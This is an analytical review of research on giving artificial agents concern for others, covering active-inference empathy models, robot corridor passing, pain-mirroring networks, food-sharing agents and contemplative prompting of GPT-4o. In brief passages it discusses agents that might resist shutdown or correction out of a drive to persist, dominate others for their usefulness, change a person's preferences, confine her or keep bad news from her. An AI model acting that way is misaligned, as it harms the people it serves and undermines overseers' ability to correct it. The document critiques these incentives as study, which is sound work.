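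In *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (2024), Matsumura and colleagues give robots a way to act on another agent's needs. According to Albarracin and colleagues, the robot simulates the other agent's perspective by reusing a generative model with the same structure as its own. It estimates the other's internal state, takes that estimate into account when it evaluates its own policies, and can choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy. The implementation draws on social-force models, which treat moving agents as if their destinations pulled them forward and nearby agents and walls pushed them away.

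Matsumura and colleagues report in their abstract that, with two agents, the empathic one shortened the other's journey by 13.7% and widened the gap between them by 25.8% compared with standard active inference, while its own journey became 8.2% longer. If each would otherwise have travelled 10 metres, the other would now travel 8.63 metres and the empathic agent 10.82, saving the pair about half a metre. Under the λ formula, an agent that cared only about distance would accept this trade at any λ above 0.37.

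These measurements show what happened to the other agent, so they are better evidence than a fall in the empathic agent's own estimate of the other's free energy. They still depend on an assumption about what the other agent wanted. A shorter journey, for example, helps only if that agent was trying to get somewhere. The abstract does not specify whether the autonomous mobile robots were physical or simulated, and it mentions no human participants.

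Matsumura and colleagues also report that their robot behaved more socially among altruistic agents and less socially among selfish ones. By contrast, an agent with a fixed λ in the prisoner's dilemma becomes slightly more cooperative when it expects its partner to defect. Perhaps the robot gives less weight to agents it judges selfish, which would be a form of conditional concern. Or perhaps selfish agents take up so much space that few considerate moves remain. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having a neighbour follow the same path every time and changing only what the robot believes about its motives.

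### A robot and a person in a corridor

In Okada and Yanagisawa's simulation, a robot and a person, both active-inference agents, start face to face and have to get past each other. One version of the person prefers to walk straight ahead, and the other prefers to walk straight ahead along one side of the corridor. The researchers paired these with three versions of the robot. One has no compassion, meaning it pursues only its own goal. Another also pursues what the person wants, and the third pursues a mistaken idea of that. They ran each condition 50 times.

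Okada and Yanagisawa judged the encounter from the person's side using affective charge, a measure from earlier work by Hesp and colleagues on emotion in active inference. As they apply it, affective charge indicates how far the person's surprise has fallen in the way she expected. They take a high value to mean that she is getting the situation she prefers. If she expects to walk straight ahead, her affective charge should be positive when the robot moves aside early and she carries on, and lower when it steps into her path and she has to stop.

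They also measured how much the direction of travel changed, assuming that a fluent pass involves fewer changes of course. Third, they tracked the probabilities that the person gave to her three possible moves (continuing straight ahead, veering left or veering right). They interpreted large shifts in these probabilities from one moment to the next as hesitation.

In an example run with correct compassion, the two passed smoothly. The person's affective charge stayed positive for longer, and her probabilities shifted less, than in a halting run without compassion. Across the runs, compassion made a smooth pass more likely and improved fluency. Mistaken compassion also reduced surprise in some cases compared with no compassion. Okada and Yanagisawa show these comparisons in charts but don't give the size of the differences in the text.

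Affective charge is a somewhat circular test here. It depends on whether the simulated person gets what she prefers, and the designers of a robot with correct compassion included those preferences among its goals. Changes of direction are a more independent test because they can be calculated without using anyone's preferences.

Mistaken compassion may have succeeded because both versions of the person want to walk straight ahead, so a robot that confused one with the other would still be right about most of what she wanted. A robot that thought she wanted to turn back would probably do worse than one that ignored her. Alternatively, any additional preference may help by making the robot more decisive. Two people who meet head-on and each choose a side at random block each other half the time, whereas a person can plan around a robot that keeps firmly to one side. The researchers could test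 this by adding a robot that prefers a side of the corridor chosen without regard to the person. If it did as well as the mistaken robot, the benefit would have come from decisiveness.

Okada and Yanagisawa note as a limitation that when their robot infers what the person will do, it doesn't consider which action she would judge best given her own predictions. The robot therefore has her preferences but lacks a full model of how she acts on them. By contrast, the agents that Pitliya and colleagues built planned around another agent's goals but gave those goals no weight. Okada and Yanagisawa propose a model that infers the desirable actions of both parties together, and say that their implementation of compassion would have to change accordingly.

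### Turning another's cry into one's own pain

Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, model pain instead of preferences. Their agent learns to recognise pain in others from its own experience of pain. The model combines a formula for artificial pain with a spiking neural network, whose units communicate by brief pulses, as nerve cells do.

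Artificial pain is based on free energy, which rises when a damaged body stops behaving as the agent's model predicts. The agent estimates the state of its body, $\hat\phi$, and uses a function $g$ to predict what it should sense in that state. It compares this prediction with what it actually senses, $s$, and compares its estimate with the state it had expected, $\mu$. With both variances set to 1, the free energy is

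$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s-g(\hat\phi)\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\hat\phi-\mu\big]^2$$

Suppose a robot tries to bend a joint by 3 units, but damage stops the joint at 1. If its sensor measures the angle directly, the estimate that minimises free energy is 2, halfway between the expected and sensed values, and $F$ is 1. With a working joint, $F$ would be 0. In the full version for robots, vision and proprioception (sensing the body's own position) contribute separate prediction errors.

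Because the formula measures error, it can miss damage the robot has come to expect. If the robot learned that its joint always stops at 1, the expected and sensed values would match and $F$ would return to 0, even though the joint would still be broken.

The network then learns to connect the agent's own pain with signs of pain in others. When the agent is in pain, it produces an outward sign, such as a cry, and hears itself. The neurons that produce the cry and those that perceive it are active at nearly the same time, so the connections between them grow stronger. Later, when the agent hears a companion cry out, the sound activates the neurons that would produce the same cry, and these activate the agent's own representation of pain. Neurons that respond both to performing an action and to perceiving it are called mirror neurons.

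This gives the agent something like a shared feeling, which the λ formula leaves out, but the agent could also mistake its companion's pain for its own. To address this, Feng and colleagues add anti-mirror neurons, which fire when the agent itself cries out and fall silent when it hears another agent cry out, so the overall pattern of activity differs between the two cases.

Feng and colleagues apply the model to a grid world in which agents rescue companions in pain. They present it as more biologically plausible than earlier models of empathy, most of which recognise and imitate expressions or tones of voice without giving the machine an emotional state of its own.

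When testing for concern, the link between mirrored pain and rescue matters more than the resemblance to the brain. A rescue would be stronger evidence of concern if the agent could have ended its mirrored pain with less effort by walking out of earshot.

### Looking from where the other stands

Imagining how the world looks to someone else is central to the work of Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) in *The Projective Consciousness Model*, although an agent can respond to another's cry without doing this. They propose that consciousness is an internal three-dimensional space organised around a point of view. The space follows projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, and the agent can transform it to simulate another point of view. The agent attaches value to what it represents in this space, including the value of finding things out, and chooses actions by minimising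 free energy or by related methods of control.

The geometry makes the same scene look different from different positions. In a simple perspective drawing, an object's apparent width is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. A stove 1 metre from the warden and 4 metres from the agent therefore looks four times as wide to the warden as to the agent. If the agent gives more importance to things that look larger, it can recognise that the stove matters more from the warden's position.

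Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. At the first level, a person can tell whether someone else can see an object. At the second, they can also work out how the scene looks to that person, which takes longer the more the two lines of sight differ. Two-year-olds show signs of the first level, while the second seems to develop fully at around five. Rudrauf and colleagues base their simulations of theory of mind largely on the second level.

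They use the same approach to simulate empathy and its effects on emotion regulation and behaviour, and they review applications in robotics and virtual humans. They acknowledge that no single implementation yet unites all the components and that some simulations needed ad hoc solutions.

Imagining another's viewpoint isn't enough to make an agent help. By imagining the scene from the warden's position, the agent can work out that the stove fills much of his view, but not that he likes warmth. It also needs a reason to act on that preference. In the group's 2020 model, that reason came from the separate table of how strongly individuals influence one another's preferences. An experimenter could test what the geometry contributes to helping by giving two agents the same preferences and influence table, but letting only one of them simulate the other's viewpoint.

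### Feeding a hungry partner

The clearest comparison between knowing about a need and acting on it comes from outside active inference. Yoshida and Man trained their agents by reinforcement learning in a 2024 paper and its 2025 successor. Experiments with brown capuchin monkeys inspired their food-sharing task. In those experiments, two monkeys sat on either side of a mesh, and the one with food sometimes let the other have some.

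Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, the agent that has the food. The first couldn't observe its partner's energy and had only its own drive. The second could observe the partner's energy but also had only its own drive. The third couldn't observe the partner's energy, but the partner's drive was added to its own with a weight of 0.5. The fourth had both the observation and the added drive. Yoshida and Man call observation "cognitive empathy" and the added drive "affective empathy", although the added drive is closer to giving weight to another's outcomes than to sharing a feeling.

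They used three environments:

| | Food sharing | Five-position track | Open field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The possessor | The possessor | Both agents |
| How energy falls | 0.1 chance per step of dropping from high to low | By 0.003 per step | By 0.001 per step |
| Effect of food | Energy becomes high | Energy rises by 0.1 | Energy rises by 0.1 (0.3 in the 2024 paper) |
| The episode ends if either agent | Stays low for ten steps in a row | Leaves the range from −1 to 1 | Falls below −1 |

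On the track, food is available at the right-hand end and the partner is stuck at the left. The possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and pass it to the partner. In the open field both agents can move and gather food, but an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. Random accidents can also immobilise an agent.

In all three environments, only agents with the added drive learned to help, and their pairs survived much longer. In the food-sharing task, a partner that starts with high energy and never gets fed lasts about 20 steps on average, out of a maximum of 2,000. Possessors with the added drive passed food to a low-energy partner more often if they could observe the partner's energy.

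In the open field, Yoshida and Man recorded an agent finding food and bringing it to a partner too low on energy to move. The partner could then move again. The helper had the added drive but could not directly observe its partner's energy.

In the food-sharing task, observation alone was almost certain to fail. The possessor is rewarded only for changes in its drive, and a possessor that always eats keeps its drive constant, so its reward is zero at every step. It therefore loses no reward when its partner starves and the episode ends. If Yoshida and Man had instead rewarded the possessor for each step the episode continued, it would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner.

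In the open field, agents without the added drive didn't learn to help, even though helping was more likely to benefit them there. An agent might later need its partner to rescue it, and Yoshida and Man trained both agents with one shared network, so if one learned to rescue, the other did too.

This may be because the agents discount future rewards by 1% per step. While both agents can move, each has a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step, or about one every 2,000 steps. A reward 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its full value, so an agent deciding whether to help now would give almost no weight to being rescued after its own next accident. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more patient agents would help each other out of self-interest, as the agents that planned ahead against tit-for-tat did in the prisoner's dilemma.

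In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man also had possessors infer their partner's energy from its outward expression, a list of five numbers. The possessors used a decoder trained on their own expressions. The table gives the average number of steps that pairs survived on the track, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
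| Observes the decoded energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Has the added drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Has the added drive and observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Has the added drive and observes the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at the preferred energy level of zero and was never fed would reach −1 after about 333 steps. The pairs in the first two rows lasted roughly that long, which suggests that the possessors hardly fed their partners.

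Possessors that only observed their partner let it starve, even though they could easily have fed both of them. Starting at the food source, the possessor can pick up food, walk four steps to the partner, pass the food and walk back in ten steps. Eating a meal of its own takes another two. Each agent needs a meal only about once every 33 steps, which leaves the possessor idle most of the time.

Too much help is also dangerous on the track, because the episode ends if the partner's energy rises above 1. Repeating this 12-step routine without a break would raise the partner's energy by about 0.064 each time, so a partner starting from zero would go over the limit after about 16 rounds. Possessors that could observe the partner's energy could avoid this. With a trained decoder, pairs survived longer on average when the possessor also observed the partner than with the added drive alone, but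 the confidence intervals overlap.

Yoshida and Man did not expect untrained decoders to help, and in the food-sharing task they didn't. On the track, some pairs with untrained decoders survived for a long time, which the researchers suggest may be because energy varies continuously there. The wide confidence intervals fit the idea that an untrained decoder works by luck. With 20 runs, an interval of about ±800 means that the spread in survival between runs was larger than the averages of about 1,150, so a few pairs probably lasted very long while most starved early. Some random decoders may happen to produce a lower estimate of the partner's drive after it eats, which would reward the possessor for feeding its partner, while others would reward letting the partner go hungry.

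All of these experiments set the weight at 0.5, so they can't show how much weight an agent needs before it helps, or how its behaviour would change if helping required a greater sacrifice. The prisoner's dilemma experiments did vary the weight, but they didn't model hunger or distance.

### Trials with people

A brief search found no later study in which an active-inference robot acted on a person's preferences or needs and researchers measured whether the person benefited. Keio University's page on Shingo Murata lists two papers from 2026 that apply active inference to real-world robot control and to physical interaction between people and robots. Judging by their titles, they are about control, exploration and goal-directed behaviour. In *Investigating the impact of free energy based behavior on human*, people rated how much they felt they were interacting with an agent that used the free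 energy principle to choose its body movements. These ratings don't measure whether the agent gave any weight to people's interests.

A conference talk subtitled "Active Inference with Compassion", *Research on generative models for natural passing behavior between agents*, may continue the corridor work, but the programme lists no results.

Okada and Yanagisawa had already run an experiment in which people rated their surprise at a robot's movements, and in 2022 they were planning one on passing a robot in a corridor. They considered two designs. In one, participants walk past the robot, so their movements affect what it does and each encounter differs slightly. In the other, participants watch an encounter from the outside, so the researchers can show everyone the same ideal encounter, but participants don't have to get past the robot themselves. They planned to test first whether the viewpoint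 changes how surprised people say they are.

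## Where could concern for others come from if nobody sets it by hand?

In the earlier experiments, the designers chose how much weight an agent gave to another's outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can show what such a weight does but not where it comes from. Researchers have suggested that an agent might learn concern from its partners, develop it through having a body that can fail, or come to it by distinguishing less sharply between itself and others.

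### Learning it from the partner

Albarracin and colleagues propose that λ could change on three timescales. Within one relationship, the agent would raise λ for a partner that seemed well disposed and lower it for one that exploited it. Over its development, the agent would slowly learn λ as a prior from how its dealings with others turned out. Over generations, selection would act on λ as on any other inherited trait.

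As of August 2026 they had not implemented this, although they mention that their group is working on a λ that depends on the agent's own resources. A brief search found no later paper with an adaptive λ. The closest existing agent is probably the Bayesian Reciprocator, whose concern already depends on how it judges its partner.

A simple rule for the shortest timescale would move λ part of the way towards the agent's estimate of its partner's weight, $\hat\lambda_j$, after each round:

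$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta(\hat\lambda_j - \lambda_i)$$

If two agents start with concern levels of 0.8 and 0.2, judge each other correctly and move a quarter of the way towards each other's level each round ($\eta = 0.25$), they are at 0.65 and 0.35 after one round and eventually converge to 0.5. That is enough for both to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma that Albarracin and colleagues used. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they converge to 0.3, where each would rather defect against a partner it expects to cooperate. If both start at 0, they stay there. The total never changes, so this rule can redistribute concern between agents but can't create it.

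Albarracin and colleagues also sketch a mechanism based on precision. When modelling a partner reliably improves the agent's predictions, the agent gives that model more precision and empathises more. When the partner turns hostile, precision drops and the agent falls back on its own point of view. But a hostile partner can be very easy to predict, as the constant defector was in their tests. If λ rose with predictive accuracy, the agent would have cared a great deal about the partner that was exploiting it.

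They say that optimising precision is "motivationally neutral", because it determines when modelling others is useful and not what the agent uses the model for. They think something like social urges is needed to fill this gap, such as a need for affiliation that the agent can satisfy only if its partner does well. Such urges would explain why λ is above zero, but they would then need an explanation of their own.

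Making λ depend on the agent's resources would address a different problem, which is that an agent may give away its last meal. A fixed λ can already partly prevent this if needs become more pressing as resources run out, as they do in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest that the payoff differences in their simulations supply a selection gradient. With random pairing, it favours selfishness. Suppose a share $x$ of the population always cooperates, as agents with a high fixed λ nearly do, and the rest always defect. A cooperator earns $3x$ on average and a defector earns $4x + 1$, so defectors earn more whatever $x$ is.

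Cooperators can do better if they tend to meet each other. If a fraction $r$ of each agent's encounters is with its own type and the rest are random, cooperators earn more when

$$3r > 1 + (1-r)x$$

Cooperators need $r$ to be above 1/3 when they are a few among many defectors, and above 1/2 when they make up almost everyone. Living among relatives or choosing partners might be enough. Otherwise, selection would presumably favour agents whose concern is conditional.

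The most serious objection is that concern learned from a partner may be only reciprocity, where the agent gives weight to others only while they give weight to it. Testing it in a final, unobserved round would distinguish it from a selfish planner, because an agent whose λ has risen would still cooperate with a partner that had treated it well. But the test wouldn't rule out reciprocity, since the same agent might do nothing for a stranger who had never had the chance to treat it well.

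A better test is whether λ falls when a partner can no longer help. Suppose the warden, who has always been kind, breaks both legs and can do nothing more for the agent. λ will drift down if it tracks the benefits the agent receives, but it should stay where it is if it tracks the warden's disposition, because his injury is no evidence that he has become unkind. In the second case, the agent would still care little about an injured partner it knew to be unkind, but its concern for the warden would not depend on getting anything in return.

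An agent that learns its prior over a lifetime among reciprocators might keep a high λ even with people who can't repay it. How a disposition arose doesn't determine what it aims at. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents' genes survive, but parents want their children to be well.

### Having a body that can fail

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that concern for others could come from the agent's own fragility. They frame the proposal in terms of reinforcement learning but say it could also be explored through free-energy minimisation.

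An embodied agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and even the process that chooses its actions. Unless it keeps working against this, it drifts towards terminal states, in which nothing it does makes any difference. Most simulated agents are reset after they "die", but the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues consider die permanently. They argue that because a mortal agent has to avoid terminal states and can't foresee every danger, it should keep as many options open as possible. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so over a long enough period it becomes worthwhile to protect the agents that widen them.

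Their measure of options is empowerment, which has a standard definition in information theory:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a;s')$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, maximized over the ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A dead agent has one possible result, so its empowerment is zero.

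Suppose that each day the agent in the hut can bring about four different situations by itself (1.39 nats) or eight with the warden's help (2.08 nats). The warden falls ill. If the agent nurses him, it has only two options that day (0.69 nats), but he recovers by the next morning. If it doesn't, he stays in bed. Added up over two days, the agent's empowerment is 2.77 nats either way. Over three days, nursing him gives more, 4.85 nats against 4.16. Concern for the warden's health can therefore follow from self-preservation and a long enough planning horizon, without any λ.

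Now suppose the patient is a guest who can't help with anything. The agent loses 0.69 nats by nursing the guest on the first day and gains nothing afterwards, however far ahead it looks. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this side of the argument, writing that actions protecting others' capacity to act become "instrumentally valuable" when the agent's own options depend on those others.

Uncertainty extends the protection considerably. In an open-ended world, an agent can rarely be sure that someone will never be useful. If the guest has a probability $q$ of turning out to be as helpful as the warden, the agent gains by nursing the guest over $n$ days when $q(n-1) > 1$. Over eleven days, any chance better than one in ten is enough, and over a year the chance can be tiny. This seems to be the best defence of the argument, and it would cover children, strangers and most people who are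 ill. It wouldn't cover someone who is certain to die this week. This gap is awkward because eldercare is the paper's first example of a setting where artificial agents must provide reliable care.

An agent can also find others useful while dominating them. The eight situations count the same whether the warden helps freely or under threat, and a warden who did exactly as he was told might give the agent more control than one with plans of his own. Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that restricting others is often a mistake in the long run, because it leaves everyone with fewer possible futures and makes everyone more vulnerable. Their case for cooperation is for "sufficiently interdependent" settings, so it is less reassuring about an agent strong enough to do without the others.

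The paper describes a second route to care, which depends less directly on usefulness. An agent only partly controls even its own body, so the self can't be sharply separated from the world by what the agent controls. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that other agents may become part of the agent's self-model if they coordinate reliably with it, much as social animals quickly identify with those that imitate them or move in time with them. An attachment formed in this way might outlast the partner's usefulness. But it forms through reliable coordination, and a person with dementia may lose the ability to coordinate reliably.

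Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a framework without new experiments and rely on results from other work. In one of these results, on homeostatic coupling, agents helped a partner only when the designers had added the partner's drive to the agents' own. This supports the idea that a wider self produces care, but it counts against the idea that vulnerability produces the wider self, since the agents that didn't help could starve too.

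Other work studies agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. They behave somewhat like animals, heading straight for food when their energy is low and wandering when it isn't. In a simulation of an agent and a pet, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more, although the agent had no explicit goal of helping.

According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, this happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states. If the pet's position counts towards the variety that the agent maximises, a pet that can reach four places instead of one adds at most 1.39 nats. The pet's freedom then counts in the agent's objective from the start. But a pet running around in panic could add as much as a happy one.

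Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the drive to persist, which is supposed to produce care, might also lead an agent to resist shutdown or correction. But they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

### Loosening the boundary of the self

Some Buddhist-inspired proposals treat the boundary between self and other as a mistake to correct. In *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity*, Ho, Nakamura and Swain argue that people lack compassion because they misperceive the situation they are in. They model two people as active-inference agents with internal, sensory and active states. When the two are strongly coupled, each one's actions ($A$) become nearly all of the other's sensory input ($S$):

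$$A_1 \approx S_2, \qquad A_2 \approx S_1$$

They claim that the pair then minimises free energy collectively if and only if one person's surprise falls without increasing the other's. This has to be a rule that neither may gain at the other's expense, because the pair's total surprise can fall even when one person's rises. If one person's surprise falls by 1 nat and the other's rises by 0.2, the total still falls by 0.8. Such a rule is already a form of concern, and coupling alone doesn't impose it.

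Ho and colleagues apply the same diagnosis to the prisoner's dilemma. They express the players' real situation as a product and the mistaken view of it as a difference:

$$\text{real: Play}_A \times \text{Play}_B \qquad\qquad \text{mistaken: Play}_A - \text{Play}_B$$

On the mistaken view, the two payoffs always sum to zero, so each player can gain only what the other loses. The product stands for the Buddhist idea that an effect comes from a cause together with its conditions. It can't be ordinary multiplication, because that would give both players the same payoff even when only one defects.

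One of the paper's two hypotheses is that people go wrong by thinking that the payoff is a linear function of the two moves. In the paper's own example, it is one. Alice and Bob each face up to three years in prison. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, Alice's payoff in years is

$$-2 - c_A + 2c_B$$

Cooperating adds one year to Alice's sentence whatever Bob does, and takes two years off his. Both players can gain if they both cooperate, because each takes more time off the other's sentence than they add to their own. A player could understand this in linear terms.

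Alice would still do better by defecting in any single round, so Ho and colleagues rely on repeated rounds. They recommend tit-for-tat with forgiveness, which occasionally lets a defection go unpunished, though never the first one. Without forgiveness, one accidental defection would leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns to defect. Each would then serve an average of 1.5 years per round, instead of the 1 year they would serve by cooperating.

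The paper describes compassion as a commitment to the best strategies "even if assessed for one's own sake only". This is a useful result for parties who will keep meeting, such as partners or neighbouring countries. But the game-theoretic argument gives no reason to help someone who will never be able to return the favour, so it is open to the same objection as a λ learned from the partner.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, report a proposal by Doctor and colleagues (2022) that care drives intelligence. On this view, an agent that tries to relieve more kinds of suffering needs to understand more of the world, so its "light cone", the range of things it can concern itself with, expands. The model for such an agent is the Bodhisattva of Mahayana Buddhism, who undertakes to serve all sentient beings. Laukkonen and colleagues infer that scaling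 up intelligence and scaling up compassion become the same thing.

The first step is plausible because ambitious aims require a lot of knowledge, but those aims need not involve concern for others. A grain trader who follows droughts on every continent has a very wide horizon but may be hoping for a bad harvest. The proposal might explain how caring makes an agent intelligent, but it doesn't explain how intelligence would lead to concern for others.

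Laukkonen and colleagues' own proposal is to build AI systems around four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. They use active inference to show how this might work, without claiming that such systems would have to run on it. Emptiness means holding beliefs and goals lightly, and they represent it with an exponent α on the agent's prior:

$$F = E_q[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o|s) - \alpha \ln p(s)]$$

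The lower α is, the less hold the prior has. For non-duality, the agent forms a joint belief about its own states and the environment's, and a further precision parameter, $\gamma_e$, governs how much the environment's states contribute to its evidence. The intention is that the agent stops treating itself as a separate thing that matters more. Boundless care adds others' well-being, $w$, to the hidden states:

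$$F_{\text{care}} = E_q[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(o|s,w,\gamma_w) - \ln p(s,w|u) - \ln p(u)]$$

Here $u$ is the agent's policy and $\gamma_w$ is a precision that the designers would raise for signs of distress.

Suppose the agent believes that the warden is well with probability 0.9, and that he would cry out with probability 0.8 if he were in distress and 0.2 if he were well. When it hears a cry, it raises the probability of distress to only 0.31, so it still believes he is probably well. If $\gamma_w = 4$ sharpens the two likelihoods to 0.996 and 0.004, the probability of distress after a cry is 0.97. A high $\gamma_w$ therefore keeps the agent from dismissing signs of distress because it expects the warden to be well.

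Being good at reading distress doesn't make the agent want others to be well, since a torturer needs that skill too. The wanting has to come from $p(s,w|u)$, if the designers write it as an expectation that others will be well and the agent acts to fulfil it. Even then, with $\gamma_w = 4$, a cry carries 2.27 nats of surprise and silence only 0.11, so the agent could reduce its surprise about as much by walking out of earshot as by helping.

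The principles can also conflict. If the agent's benevolence is a prior, an agent that holds its priors lightly will hold its benevolence lightly too. At α = 0.5, an expectation of 0.9 that others will be well acts like one of 0.75, and at α = 0 it has no effect. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They warn of "cold wisdom", an understanding of emptiness or non-duality without compassion, and say that these two principles may not be enough to ensure benevolent motives. They therefore add care as a separate principle. But then whoever builds the system supplies the care, as with λ.

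Non-duality could perhaps do more if an agent really counted others as part of itself, but people don't treat every part of themselves gently. They cut their hair, and will let a surgeon remove a gangrenous toe to save the leg. An agent that regarded humanity as one body might likewise be willing to sacrifice some people. It might also assume that others want whatever it wants.

Making care boundless also raises a question of arithmetic. The formula for $F_{\text{care}}$ has a single variable for others' well-being and leaves open how to combine many people's. Albarracin and colleagues suggest a possible extension of their own formula. The agent's own score keeps its weight of $1-\lambda$, and the other agents share λ equally, so in a group of $N$ agents each of the others gets a weight of $\lambda/(N-1)$.

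If λ = 0.6 and there are a hundred others, each gets a weight of 0.006. The agent would accept a loss of at most 0.015 nats to spare one of them a loss of 1 nat. An agent that cares about everyone in this way will do very little for any one of them unless λ is extremely close to 1.

### Prompting a language model to care

For the experiments in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen and colleagues changed only the prompts given to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The experiments don't use any of these formulas.

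In the first experiment, the model responded to 100 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The researchers left the prompts unchanged in the standard condition and applied a contemplative prompting technique in each of six others, based on emptiness, the relaxing of priors, non-duality, mindfulness, boundless care, or a combination of these principles. A language model then scored each response on seven criteria. Most of the six techniques did significantly better than the standard condition. The paper highlights an effect size of $d = 0.96$, meaning that the average scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the average response to the contemplative prompt would have scored higher than about 83% of the standard ones.

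In the second experiment, which used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prompts raised cooperation and the players' joint reward with effect sizes ($d$) above 7. In research on people, 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But a language model may give nearly the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, and $d$ grows as the variation between runs shrinks. For example, a rise in cooperation from 20% to 90% would give $d = 7$ if the standard deviation between runs were 10 percentage points.

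Laukkonen and colleagues call these pilot tests, and say they hope to move from prompting to methods that make the principles intrinsic to the system. GPT-4o learned from a great deal of human writing, so it could presumably already roughly predict how a compassionate person would respond before anyone asked it to reflect on boundless care. The results show that such a request can change its behaviour, but the concern then comes from the person writing the prompt.

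It is also unclear how much the Buddhist content contributed. The standard condition in the safety test added nothing to the prompts, so any instruction to stop and think about who could get hurt might have produced the improvement. A secular prompt of the same length would be a fairer comparison. Having people score some responses without knowing which prompt produced them would also help check whether the scoring model was rewarding compassionate language as well as safer answers.

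## Is lowering someone's free energy good for them?

An agent that gives weight to someone else's free energy helps them only if lower free energy is good for them. Da Costa and colleagues make this true by defining harm as an agent's surprise. In *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) start from a similar idea but only partly accept it. They think expected free energy is linked fairly directly to how satisfied people are, because people who keep failing to reach the outcomes they prefer will probably feel helpless. But lowering variational free energy could make someone miserable, since the belief that best fits their observations may be that they are worthless.

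### Four ways to lower it

In the earlier café example, a person prefers the café to anywhere else by 0.9 to 0.1 and doesn't know which of two doors leads there. An agent could lower her free energy by giving her what she prefers, by informing her, by shrinking her world so that nothing surprises her, or by changing what she wants. Showing her the right door does the first two. The table compares this with some interventions she would welcome less.

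| What the agent does | Her risk, by the preferences she ends up with | Her average cost, by the same preferences | Her risk, by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her to guess | 0.511 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Shows her the door | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Locks her in the café | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Makes her indifferent and leaves her to guess | 0 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Makes her prefer the bookshop by 0.99 to 0.01 and takes her there | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.303 |

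Making her indifferent brings her risk to 0, because an even chance of reaching the café matches an even preference for it. By this measure, making her indifferent is better than showing her the door, although she misses the café half the time. An agent that tries to lower her average cost instead has less reason to make her indifferent, since an indifferent person's cost is 0.693 nats wherever she ends up. But it would still do best by talking her into wanting the bookshop.

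This agent knows exactly what the person wants, but its objective favours changing what she wants whenever that is easier than providing it. When it fails her, the cause is that objective and not a mistake about what she wants. The model also has no outcome for being free to leave, so locking her in the café scores as well as showing her where the door is.

The score can also discourage honesty. Suppose the café is closed today. If she doesn't know, she still expects an even chance of reaching it, and her risk, calculated from her own beliefs, is 0.511 nats. If the agent tells her, that risk rises to 2.303 nats. An agent that uses her beliefs to calculate the risk will therefore keep bad news from her. An agent that uses its own knowledge gets 2.303 whether or not it tells her, so it has a reason to tell her only if it also counts what she learns.

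### Scoring by her earlier preferences

A simple repair, shown in the last column of the table, is to score outcomes by the preferences she had before the agent intervened. The agent then gains nothing by changing what she wants. Locking her in still scores as well as showing her the door, but the designers could fix that by including her freedom to leave among the outcomes.

The repair assumes that her earlier preferences are a good guide to her welfare. They may not be if they are adaptive preferences, which people have lowered to fit what they can get. Smith and colleagues describe a model by Hartwig and colleagues (2022) in which this happens under stress. When no available action lowers expected free energy, the person weakens the preference as a last resort. The stress response fades, but the person no longer expects anything better and may, for example, stay in an unhealthy relationship.

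If the person looking for the café had given up on cafés in this way before the agent met her, her earlier preference would already be 0.5. Leaving her to guess would then have a risk of 0 and showing her the door a risk of 0.693, so the repaired score would rate helping her as worse than leaving her to guess. The agent could look further back, to what she wanted before she gave up, but someone who has always had very little may never have had the stronger preference.

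The opposite problem arises when people are still learning what they want. Suppose she walks into the bookshop by mistake and finds that she likes it better. Under her old preferences, every later visit would still score 2.303 nats, so an agent using them would keep steering her back to the café. Using her later preferences would solve this, but would again reward the agent for shaping them. The agent could perhaps accept only changes it didn't cause, but that would rule out teaching and recommending a good book as well as manipulation. Manipulation differs from the other two in how it changes her preferences and in whether she would accept the change if she knew how it happened, and $P(o)$ represents neither.

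Some preferences are harmful even when nobody has tampered with them. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, by Joffily and Coricelli (2013), mentions a rabbit that expects to visit foxes and would not survive long if it fulfilled that expectation. *Predictive processing and candidate change processes in EMDR therapy* suggests that a drug may temporarily reduce prediction error, which encourages further use despite the long-term damage.

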